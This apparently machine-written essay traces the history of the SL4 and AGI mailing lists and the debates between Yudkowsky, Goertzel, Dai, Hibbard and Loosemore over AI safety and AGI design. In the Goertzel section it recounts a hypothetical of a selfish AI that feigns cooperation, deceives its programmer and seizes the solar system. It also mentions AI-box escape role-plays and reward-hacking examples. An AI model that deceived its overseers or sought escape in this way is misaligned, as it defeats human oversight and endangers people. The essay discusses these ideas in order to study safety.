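# The AGIRI AGI mailing list and SL4: how AGI builders and AI safety theorists came to use different forums

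## How the two lists began, 1999–2002

Much of the early online argument about how to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and how to make it safe, took place on two email lists, SL4 and the AGI list. Eliezer Yudkowsky started SL4 in February 2000, and Ben Goertzel had the AGI list running by November 2002. Over the following years, their members settled into two camps. Builders held that people would learn AI safety mainly by building and studying early systems. Friendliness theorists held that a theory of safe goals had to come before anyone built a powerful system. The camps began in the same forum and later ended up in different ones. When they began, the most prominent theorist was planning to build an AI himself.

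### The ideas and the two founders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. Goertzel contrasted it with "narrow" programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which solve problems that humans have specified for them. An AGI would take on new kinds of problem without anyone first specifying them or modifying the program. He treated generality as a matter of degree, and thought there might be minds far more general than human ones.

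Both founders expected AGI to lead to the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. The usual route in their writing was a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. In *Seed AI milestones*, a February 2002 message to SL4, Yudkowsky distinguished ordinary learning, which he called weak self-improvement, from two strong kinds, in which a system deliberately changes the contents of its own mind or deliberately rewrites its own source code. He warned against assuming that progress would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. In a hard takeoff, the later stages go so fast that an AI rises from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence before anyone can do much about it.

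If that can happen, the AI's goals matter a great deal. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more intelligent. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) covers the design features such a system would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

The name SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for grading reactions to future technology. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, gave a rule of thumb in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that you have found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones seem flaky. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what a person could accept calmly, not how much futurism they had read, as some people had assumed. Someone at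 level 2, for example, could contemplate exploring the galaxy without alarm. Level 4 was the Singularity, so the name marked the list as one for people who already accepted that the subject was worth discussing.

Yudkowsky was 20 when SL4 opened, going by the September 1979 birth date on the Effective Altruism Forum. Goertzel was older and had more conventional credentials. His *CV May 2021* lists a 1989 mathematics doctorate from Temple University. In 2000 he was leading AI work at Webmind Inc., whose team of scientists, developers and testers peaked at 45 people.

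### From the Extropians to SL4

SL4 grew out of the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. Its members had been setting up more specialised lists for some time. In September 1998 they advertised two of them in a thread called *Singularity mailing list*. One was on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, and the other was on practical ways to prepare for and survive the Singularity.

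Yudkowsky made his own first attempt the next spring. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced on 5 April that a new list would open on 11 April. (The charter says "Sunday, March 11th", evidently a slip, since 11 April was the Sunday.) He had heard three complaints about the Extropians: they said too little about what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. He intended the new list for action. Members were to propose projects and businesses, ask for help or investment, and report results, and they were to argue at length only over actual proposals. Yudkowsky approved each subscriber himself, but he said he would relax the entry requirements for any millionaire who showed even slight interest, because Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money.

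In April 1999 Yudkowsky was running a list whose declared aim was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". In its charter he ruled out the question of whether a future was desirable in principle, along with philosophy, ethics and morality, except for a brief objection to some specific, immediate action. He called the excluded questions legitimate and sent them back to the Extropians. The exclusions and the haste seem odd because he later argued that theory should come first. A few days after the charter, *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) added that anyone trying to bring about the Singularity was welcome, even someone with no reason to post.

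In November 1999, the Dutch programmer Menno Rubingh announced an even narrower mailing list, "The Artificial Intelligence Research Club", in *ANNOUNCE* (Rubingh, 1999). He intended it as a place where people who were themselves building all or part of a self-aware AI could exchange technical information and find collaborators. He excluded morality and politics, and urged anyone who thought it wrong even to consider building such a machine not to subscribe. The announcement came three years before the earliest dated messages on Goertzel's list.

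Published accounts disagree about when SL4 began. LessWrong's own history gives the date as "around 2001". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first email to 6 February 2000, as does Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which cites the list archive's index by date. The archive includes a reply by Greg A (2000), *Re: washington post article*, sent on 2 April 2000. Below it is the original message, which a member called Patrick sent to SL4 on 12 March. The list was therefore active within five weeks of the February date, so 2001 is too late.

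That exchange is also fairly typical of the early messages. Patrick had forwarded a newspaper report about Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who was warning that new technologies could bring "something like extinction" within two generations. The 1999 charter had excluded questions like whether to restrain technology, but SL4 allowed them. Greg A, the chief executive of a small software company, answered that humanity should extend its control through automation that spreads only by voluntary commerce, and gave a voicemail assistant as an example.

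Later subjects fit the list's name better. In April 2001 Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, referred an Extropian to recent SL4 discussions of an open-source seed AI, how the public would react to the Singularity, and how the Singularity Institute should deal with the press. A long post of January 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*, went through candidate technologies and estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun would run six to nine orders of magnitude faster if it were made of neutronium instead of atoms. When he announced the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics. The way he and others enforced this later caused disputes.

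### Builders on SL4, and a theorist who meant to build

Nothing in SL4's early years suggests it was a forum for people who only theorised. At the start of 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which described the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. On 15 March Yudkowsky (2000) told a correspondent who hoped to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology that the real priority was faster computers. He specified the hardware he needed, which suggests he intended to run the program. He wanted 10^17 operations a second on 10^14 bytes of memory, or 10^21 operations on 10^16 bytes to get there by brute force. He described the larger figures as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed.

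Two months later he published the design work behind it. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000), who later became an AI safety theorist, promised to explain how to build a seed AI and declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. He had rushed the document out for a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto that weekend. The programme, Foresight's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), also included a session on the risks of runaway AI, led by Peter Voss, who later founded an AGI company. Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and that it would be able to reprogram its own primary goals.

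The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky then added a note to his *Plan* saying that much of it was obsolete. The institute might not need to start a whole AI industry, he wrote, and did not currently intend to develop its system as open source. It still aimed to build the system, and outsiders took that aim seriously. In the Extropians exchange of April 2001, Adrian Tymes urged him to publish notes detailed enough for other people to build from, arguing that complex projects that stay in one person's head never get finished. Tymes thought there was a chance, in the low single digits of a percent, that handling the sudden publicity well would make the difference between a Singularity with Friendly AI by 2010 and one with unfriendly AI around 2030 or later.

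*Creating Friendly AI* carried praise from Goertzel, listed as chief technology officer of Webmind. After Webmind ran out of money and dissolved in April 2001, he and several colleagues started a new design called Novamente, and he later turned to SL4 for recruits. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) told the list on 28 February that his group was writing a seed AI "capable of initiating a hard takeoff". The design filled a 300-page manuscript. Eight people had implemented about 20% of it while also doing commercial data mining. He thought they needed three to five years to finish and test it, or one to two if another five to ten excellent people joined. He could pay only in shares, and recruits had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they saw the design.

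He said that Yudkowsky, Voss and Shane Legg, who had also posted on SL4 and later co-founded DeepMind, were moving in roughly the same direction, and that Novamente was considerably further along. He thus saw Yudkowsky as a rival designer who was behind. The long, detailed notice gives separate requirements for four vacancies: C and C++ programmers, another mathematician, someone to implement a programming language the team had already designed, and a cognitive scientist. It doesn't discuss how to make a system capable of a hard takeoff turn out well, and none of the vacancies was for someone to work on that.

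In May Goertzel (2002) returned with a questionnaire, *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*. He wanted a common basis for comparing designs, and planned to answer for Novamente once other people had improved the list. The questionnaire has more than two dozen headings. The first, on how a system represents knowledge, has 28 questions, and others cover memory, attention, language and hardware. Under "Goals" he asked whether the system had built-in basic goals and whether it could modify them, which is close to the central problem of Friendly AI. He put morality under "Personality", with questions about how the system expresses it and how much of it is learned. The questions about goals and morality were reasonable, but he gave them about the same weight as the ones about parsing noun phrases.

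Yudkowsky, in turn, wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as a chapter for a book of AGI designs that Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing. The paper divides general intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The structure of a general intelligence is a builder's subject, and Yudkowsky signed the paper as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

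### The name AGI and the AGI list

That book is also where the name took hold. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", which others found too confrontational, and in the email discussion someone proposed "artificial general intelligence". In 2002 Goertzel credited Legg with the phrase, or at least with introducing him to it. Many years later he was unsure whether it had been Legg or Voss, and remembered that Pei Wang, another AI researcher, had preferred "general artificial intelligence". Voss was using the phrase by 23 December 2001, when he offered the Extropians an introduction to his company's "AGI model" in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* (Voss, 2001). Goertzel still wrote "Real AI" in his recruiting notice two months later, but had changed to "AGI" by the May questionnaire.

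Goertzel gave the same name to a list of his own. He later wrote that he had started it in 2004, along with a companion list about the Singularity, but it was already running by November 2002. In an archived exchange, a member named James Rogers quotes a message Goertzel sent on 2 November 2002, and Goertzel's reply bears the footer of Listbox, the service that hosted the list for years. Perhaps he started the Singularity list in 2004 and confused the two dates. The AGI list was tied to the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a Goertzel organisation sponsored by Novamente.

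Goertzel described the list's purpose simply as AGI discussion. In his reply to Rogers, he was more specific about the audience. He mentioned the "serious AGI designers/builders on this list" and said their common problem was getting a reasonable degree of intelligence out of reasonable amounts of time and memory. The two had been debating whether a general problem of intelligence exists. Goertzel thought it did, and that only infinite computing power would solve it. He saw support for this view in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Any finite system can solve only a vanishing fraction of all the problems one could state, so a designer has to choose what the system will be good at.

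In another early thread, David Noziglia suspected that Goertzel and his colleagues had picked the name "AGI" to make their work sound scientific, and argued that they really wanted artificial consciousness, which no program could achieve. Goertzel admitted that the first charge was "somewhat true", but he saw no harm in a milder name if it helped funders and journal editors take the work seriously. He answered the second by saying that consciousness would arise automatically once someone had built an AGI, and that nobody needed to solve the philosophical puzzle first. Nobody in either exchange asked what goals the finished system would have, though two exchanges are a small sample of the list's early discussions.

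## The argument over theory and experiment, 2003–2006

Within months Yudkowsky was pressing Goertzel on that question on the AGI list. He wanted Goertzel to accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than humans. In early 2003 Yudkowsky tried to show this using AIXI, the mathematical agent that Goertzel had brought up the previous November. By 20 May 2003 Yudkowsky was referring Extropians back to the discussion.

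### AIXI and the game against a copy

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report he had first issued in January 2003, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible if computing power is unlimited. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime of m cycles. If it knew which environment it was in, it could find the best policy by going through all the possibilities. Since it doesn't know, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives shorter programs more weight. At the outset it ranks a policy p by

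V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r₁ + … + r_m),

where the sum runs over the possible environment programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and the r's are the rewards that p would get from q. A program one bit longer counts half as much. As the agent gains experience, it drops the programs that don't fit what it has seen.

Because no computer can run AIXI, Hutter defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. He proved that by a formal measure it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits. Its own running time is of the order of t × 2^l, and for programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301. Goertzel told the list that AIXI-tl in essence tries every program up to the length limit and runs the best one, and that the work was therefore more exciting in theory than in practice. Hutter keeps the passage on his website in *AGI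 Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Another member in the same excerpt thought the exponent could turn out small enough for human-level AGI on ordinary silicon chips.

Yudkowsky valued AIXI because Hutter had specified it completely, so nobody could answer an objection by promising a later feature, as they could with an unfinished design. He told the list that he knew of a fair, physically possible challenge that a human could meet by rational thought and AIXI-tl could not. Success would be measured only by reward, so the challenge had nothing to do with Friendliness. Goertzel answered that he didn't see this and didn't believe it.

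Shane Legg guessed that the challenge was to judge mathematical statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky said the challenge was something quite different, and he defended AIXI-tl's ability to judge such statements. He argued that if someone rewarded AIXI-tl for correct answers, it would learn whatever method the examiner used to decide what was true, and he expected it to far outperform humans.

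His actual example was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The payoffs here are illustrative and match a table for the game in Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. The agent's payoff comes first.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

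Suppose the agent thinks its copy will cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 3c on average, and defecting earns 4c + (1 − c), or 3c + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of c. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. An agent that knows the two moves must match compares only 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

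AIXI-tl has trouble seeing the match because it can't represent its opponent. It considers programs that run in t steps, while a copy of AIXI-tl needs about t × 2^l steps. AIXI has the same difficulty in another form, since it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *The Problem with AIXI*, a later dialogue by Rob B, develops this point. In it, Rob B takes Yudkowsky's side against an invented defender of AIXI, who proposes attaching a scanner to AIXI-tl so that it can read the state of its own transistors. Rob B replies that AIXI-tl would learn to predict the scanner's readings but still couldn't reason from its twin's computations to its own.

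This is a good objection to Hutter's framework, in which the agent and the environment have separate working memories and neither can read the other's. It is less clear that AIXI-tl would lose the game. In Hutter's model the environment receives the agent's action before it returns a reward, so "the other player always does what I do" is a good, short hypothesis about the environment. If the game is repeated, two exact copies with identical inputs will always make the same move, and nothing they see will count against that hypothesis. If both ever tried cooperating, each would get 3 and have a reason to continue. They could end up cooperating with a false idea of why it works. The example is stronger for a single game with no history, but even there the result depends on how much initial weight the agent gives the matching hypothesis.

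Yudkowsky generalized the example into a principle he called the Golden Law. In May 2003 he explained to the Extropians that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs. An agent should therefore choose as if it controlled the output of the mathematical object it embodies, wherever else that object is running. If an imperfect copy makes the same move with probability s, cooperating earns 3s and defecting earns 4 − 3s, so with these payoffs cooperation is better only when s is above two-thirds.

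Wei Dai, who posted on both lists, asked whether game theorists accepted this kind of reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality. Yudkowsky replied that it followed from Dai's own definition of expected utility, which weights each state of the world by its probability given that the agent makes the choice. Hal Finney reported on the Extropians list that the consensus among game theorists was that cooperating is irrational even when it brings more reward, because a player always gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Yudkowsky said he disagreed with them about what rationality is. His point about AIXI-tl didn't depend on settling that disagreement, because his challenge counted only reward, and two players who both defect get less reward than two who cooperate.

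Yudkowsky later co-wrote a paper on a related problem, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It describes programs that read each other's source code and can cooperate without being identical, but never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Because these programs can read each other's code, the result doesn't settle what AIXI-tl would do, but it did turn part of the 2003 argument into theorems.

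### Whether experience could show that a theory was needed

Yudkowsky meant the AIXI example to support a claim about Goertzel, and he asked Goertzel to agree to a test. If Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy for teaching an AI morality would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel hadn't spotted this, Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss". He could keep working on Novamente, but he would have to accept that he wasn't ready to create an AI beyond human level yet. Yudkowsky said he had had a practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

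Goertzel declined. He hadn't thought hard about AIXI, he was typing at about 90 words a minute between other jobs, and he had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments showed little about what the whole Novamente team would notice about a system they understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who understands a mental behaviour well enough to build it should see at once whether AIXI would have it. He added that being too busy to think about the danger was further evidence that Goertzel wasn't ready. Yudkowsky's second point is fair but limited. His first assumes that skill in analysing one very abstract agent carries over to a quite different engineered system, which Goertzel had just denied.

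In Yudkowsky's summary, Goertzel believed that people would learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one, and that an informal theory was enough to start with. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed how uncertain he was. He thought it might someday become clear that safe progress required a systematic theory of AGI morality. He wasn't sure anyone yet knew enough to formulate one, and he expected to learn more mainly by experimenting with AGI systems. He noted that Legg had more faith in mathematics, but he thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

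This made Goertzel's view harder to attack than the summary had been, and Yudkowsky challenged the remaining assumption, that Goertzel would learn from experience whether he needed a theory. He argued that you can't know whether you need a theory without having one, because some mistakes give no warning in time to correct them.

A programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is young, it depends on the programmer for most of its information. The programmer punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate and tells it that cooperation serves its interests, so it cooperates. The programmer sees an AI learning to be good, as the theory predicted.

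At some level of intelligence, the AI works out that the programmer is wrong on both counts. Its growth isn't linear, and it would gain more by converting humans into computronium, matter rearranged for computing, than by trading with them. It also understands deception, because explaining the logic of selfish cooperation requires explaining what cooperation guards against. So it makes up a pleasing theory about a wealthy shared economy and presents it as its current thinking. It guesses that the programmer expects, at most, something like an Einstein, and offers to design a much better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, the whole solar system is computronium. Yudkowsky thought it would take much less time, but chose a year because Goertzel disagreed with him about the speed.

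The example shows that a selfish AI with reason to behave can act just as well under supervision as a good one, however long the programmer watches. But the story also assumes that the AI goes from harmless to unstoppable without passing through a stage where it is clever enough to try deceiving people but not clever enough to succeed. If growth is slow, a builder may well catch a clumsy lie and learn from it. Goertzel's method therefore depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. It also depends on the programmer knowing what to look for, and the programmer in the example doesn't because their theory is bad.

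Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a "deep and nonobvious challenge", and said Yudkowsky had done a great job of demonstrating it. He also agreed that a silent failure was clearly possible. But he did not accept that it was likely, because he had found no estimate, even a rough one, of the probability in Yudkowsky's writings, and no demonstration that the chance of getting morality right by accident was insignificant.

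Yudkowsky conceded that his published writings didn't show it. The conclusion came from what he called his "vast body of unpublished theory". According to this theory, a moral AI has to contain a particular set of information too large to arise by chance. A programmer could get it only by transferring it from existing humans or by repeating human evolution in impossible detail. An AI that merely left people alive and regretful would be about as hard to build. He admitted that he couldn't formally prove that silent failure was likely, since its likelihood depended on the mistakes people tend to make. He could say only that every error about AI morality he had met so far would lead to silent failure.

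Yudkowsky suggested a way for Goertzel to judge claims he couldn't check. When an expert's reasoning was too long to explain, Goertzel could test the conclusions that the expert could explain, and use the results to judge the rest. Yudkowsky offered the AIXI challenge as one of these, and said it came from a theory of "Golden correlations" that he had explained to only two other people. The method is reasonable, but the AIXI challenge was a poor test of the claim in question. Finding a flaw in AIXI is evidence that Yudkowsky understood decision-making agents, but only weak evidence about how often a programmer's mistakes will stay hidden. He was asking Goertzel to change his plans largely on trust. In the same message, he wrote that he couldn't tell which experts on international politics to believe, and ended up not knowing.

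A year later Goertzel still wanted experiments first. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that understanding the risks would take much more research, mostly with "primitive" AIs far more advanced than any that then existed. He had also concluded by then that teaching an AI to behave ethically was not enough and that its designers should build ethical principles into its architecture, which brought him closer to Yudkowsky on method. The two remained far apart on goals. Goertzel considered a principle of maximising happiness and growth, but said it was definitely not Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, since humans are far from maximally happy and a universe run on it would probably not keep them. He preferred to add choice as a third value, but where two beings' wills conflicted, he would still side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall.

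### The Gödel machine's proof checker, October 2004

By October 2004 Yudkowsky was working on a more technical form of the same worry. He asked how a self-improving AI could know that its next version would be as trustworthy as the current one. The thread, "[agi] A difficulty with AI reflectivity", has the AGI list's tag in its subject line, and a copy is in the SL4 archive. It concerned the Gödel machine, a design by Hutter's colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. It may also rewrite the part that checks these proofs.

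To justify installing a new checker, it would naturally argue that everything the new checker accepts will be true and therefore safe to act on. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument even for the old checker, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky suggested on 21 October that handling rewrites of the checker separately from all other rewrites might rescue the design.

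Wei Dai thought this unnecessary. The designer could choose the starting axioms so that the machine could justify a new checker only by proving that it accepted exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. The advantage was that the machine would only have to show that two programs always gave the same answer, not that its proofs were true. Dai acknowledged that the machine would miss every improvement its axioms couldn't justify. It could also never correct a mistake in the axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function, and he didn't see how anyone could define that function safely for a general AI.

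Yudkowsky replied the next day by asking how to do it. A chess program can use a method called alpha-beta to skip parts of its search, and one can prove that it will reach the same answer as a full search. That proof deals with certainties, but most useful shortcuts work only some of the time. To justify such a shortcut, the machine would have to prove that the shortcut *probably* raises expected utility, when its information about the world consists only of chains of conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for such proofs and asked whether anyone had seen one. He also asked which axioms Dai had in mind.

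The reply did not refute Dai's narrower idea, because a new checker that provably matches the old one isn't a shortcut that works only some of the time. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the rest of the machine, where nearly all the useful rewrites would be, and to the step from "faster" to "better". The two agreed about the utility function. Yudkowsky called Dai's remark about it the whole problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell, and added that it was hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for leaving it out unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

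This exchange went much better than the one with Goertzel. Each man stated what he didn't know, and neither asked the other to take anything on trust. Both also thought the theory was necessary, and nobody was building the machine they were discussing.

### Smiles and pictures of smiles, June 2006

The third argument was with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and went back to at least 2003. That year Yudkowsky complained to Goertzel that when he explained why reinforcement alone would not make an AI Friendly, Hibbard replied that he was ignoring temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Now Yudkowsky was asking for comments on a draft chapter about AI risk that used a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. The chapter was for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher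 Nick Bostrom. The messages went to SL4, the AGI list and two transhumanist lists.

In the article, Hibbard had proposed giving a superintelligent AI a built-in ability to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it for producing that happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI, having learned from pictures of smiling people, might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared this possibility to a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

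Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario was contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. On 7 June Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning couldn't produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard also thought it would be fairer to criticize his later design, in which he had replaced fixed, built-in recognition with continual learning of what people are and what makes them happy. This design would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and would give a dead person the lowest possible happiness score so that the AI had no motive to kill unhappy people.

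Yudkowsky's answer of 12 June is the clearest argument in the three exchanges. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile, but said that a trivial program could too, since the two images are different strings of ones and zeros. His point was that the images alone don't determine which of them the AI puts in the category it is trying to produce.

He illustrated this with two sets of data. In the first, the trainer marks three human smiles as positive and twelve other things, all dogs, cats, boats and a car, as negative. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets a second set, which includes two human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. "Smiling human" and "smile-shaped thing" both fit the first set perfectly, but in the second set "smiling human" picks out two items and the other rule picks out five. More computing power won't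 reveal which rule the trainer had in mind, because both fit the trainer's data. If the programmers don't know which rule the AI has learned, they may find out only when its circumstances change.

In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard said that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of what words cover, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face isn't a human. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to agree with them. This proposal is better than the one in the 2001 article because an AI that kept checking with people could show them a smiley face, be told it isn't a human, and drop the wrong rule.

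Yudkowsky had anticipated it. Hibbard's 2004 paper already had human agreement as a first layer of reward, and Yudkowsky asked why such an AI wouldn't settle for tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The programmers would again have to use examples to specify what counts as agreement. Hibbard's reply didn't really address this. He protested that he had never proposed neural networks, and repeated that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn the consensus. It probably would, but an AI can know exactly what people mean by agreement and still get its reward from something else that happened to fit the training examples.

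Hibbard had the stronger argument on another point. He had asked for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must fail, and Yudkowsky didn't give one. The two data sets show that training can leave the goal undetermined, but not how often an AI would settle on the wrong rule or whether continued correction would catch it in time. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly forever, and thought that making it "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He also suspected that the proof Yudkowsky wanted was incompatible with how effective learning systems work, since they rely on things like random mutation and "crazy ideas".

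Yudkowsky had no finished alternative to offer. Hibbard had remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, his book from five years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He thought that some of its criticisms of other methods held up, and that it was far easier to say what was wrong than what was right.

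He kept the 2001 quotation in his chapter because he found nothing in the later papers that would be as clear to an outside reader. He offered a footnote saying that Hibbard's proposal had changed and linking to Hibbard's response. Hibbard thanked him for the footnote and said he would still be dissatisfied if the chapter used an AI that could rule the world but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human.

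## Moderation, shared members and the decline of the lists, 2004 onward

In August 2006, two months after the exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky banned another critic, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, while the two were arguing on SL4. People who had followed the dispute still disagreed about the ban six years later.

### What newcomers to SL4 could expect

SL4's organisers made little effort to attract beginners. They also ran a chat room, usually with a dozen or more people in it. On their 2004 web page, they described it as much less formal than the mailing list and, unlike the list, "sometimes newbie-friendly", but warned that a helpful stranger there might be someone who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish". The page listed scheduled chats in Atlanta time, which they called Singularity Standard Time.

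Yudkowsky had called SL4 a "topic focus" list in 2002. Some readers later remembered its moderation as unusually intolerant of sloppy thinking, but one former reader complained mainly that the list had too little moderation, was very repetitive, and had a long-standing member who kept misunderstanding basic computer science. The same reader agreed that the list had plenty of good discussion before 2006. Members had posted reports of "AI-box" experiments, for example, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

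These memories are compatible. A moderator can be severe with a few people and still let the same arguments go round for years.

### The Loosemore ban

The quarrel began with psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a second chapter for Bostrom's book, on biases in how people judge global risks. It describes a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two claims

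P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The SL4 discussion was about whether futurists such as Ray Kurzweil make it when they forecast.

Loosemore objected on 3 May 2006 in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006). He argued that people fill in what a question leaves out. In ordinary conversation, someone who hears both options will probably take "bank teller" to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer could well be correct.

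Loosemore also addressed a harder case, in which two groups of students had answered different questions. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and gave a higher figure. Neither group saw the other's question, so the contrast between the questions could not have affected their answers. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second was really estimating the chance of a deadly earthquake. He presented this as a possibility that needed testing.

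Loosemore's first point is a reasonable objection to the Linda question on its own. His second explains how the students might have made their mistake, but it doesn't make their answer correct, because a flood from any cause is at least as likely as a flood from an earthquake, whatever they were picturing.

He also thought these errors came from mental processes that are more useful in ordinary life than calculating probabilities. He argued that researchers who believed thought is, or should be, a matter of judging probabilities might therefore overlook what makes human minds powerful. The experiments couldn't settle this argument about how to design an AGI.

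Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that experimenters had disproved the alternative reading long ago, and that he had been summarising the mainstream conclusions of thousands of papers. Loosemore had also tried another of the tests on himself, which was to choose among three strings of the letters R and G. He chose the second because of its proportions of Rs and Gs, without noticing that the first was shorter. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard result, and that the standard explanation was that people judge how typical something looks instead of how probable it is. He added that the field already regarded such shortcuts as often useful. He had the stronger argument here, since Loosemore had presented that view as an alternative to the field's default assumption.

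Yudkowsky had less evidence for his judgement of Loosemore himself. Loosemore had said he had discussed these questions at length with researchers on reasoning, including Mike Oaksford, whom he knew from two universities, and had listed several others he thought would agree with him. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. One of the two was Phil Johnson-Laird, whose work Loosemore had mentioned only to say he had criticised it. Yudkowsky declined to accuse Loosemore of bluffing because he thought Loosemore was too unaware of the field to bluff about it.

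The next day Loosemore started reposting his old messages in numbered parts under the title *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. By that evening he had reached at least part nine, which included his May argument about Linda (Loosemore 2006). He also offered to accept an outside expert's verdict on the dispute, and said anyone could nominate the expert. Before the end of the month Yudkowsky banned him and told the list to stop discussing the matter. By then Yudkowsky was accusing him of dishonesty as well as ignorance. One reader later summarised the charge as being that Loosemore had failed to recognise a variant of a well-known reasoning experiment, so he must be lying about being a cognitive scientist.

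Loosemore gave his account in 2012, when he was teaching mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State. He said that there had been no dishonesty, that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context, and that he was banned because Yudkowsky needed to stop the proposal for an outside expert. He said he had been raising technical concerns since 2005 or 2006. He thought the Singularity Institute was wrong to assume that a future AI would be driven by a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is. He believed such a system might be too unstable ever to reach human-level intelligence, and that another kind of motivation might be both stable and friendly.

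Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had written that April that Loosemore was banned for dishonest messages. Loosemore answered that Muehlhauser was treating an allegation as an established fact. The timing fits both accounts, since the ban came soon after the offer of arbitration, as Loosemore said, and soon after the messages that Yudkowsky considered dishonest.

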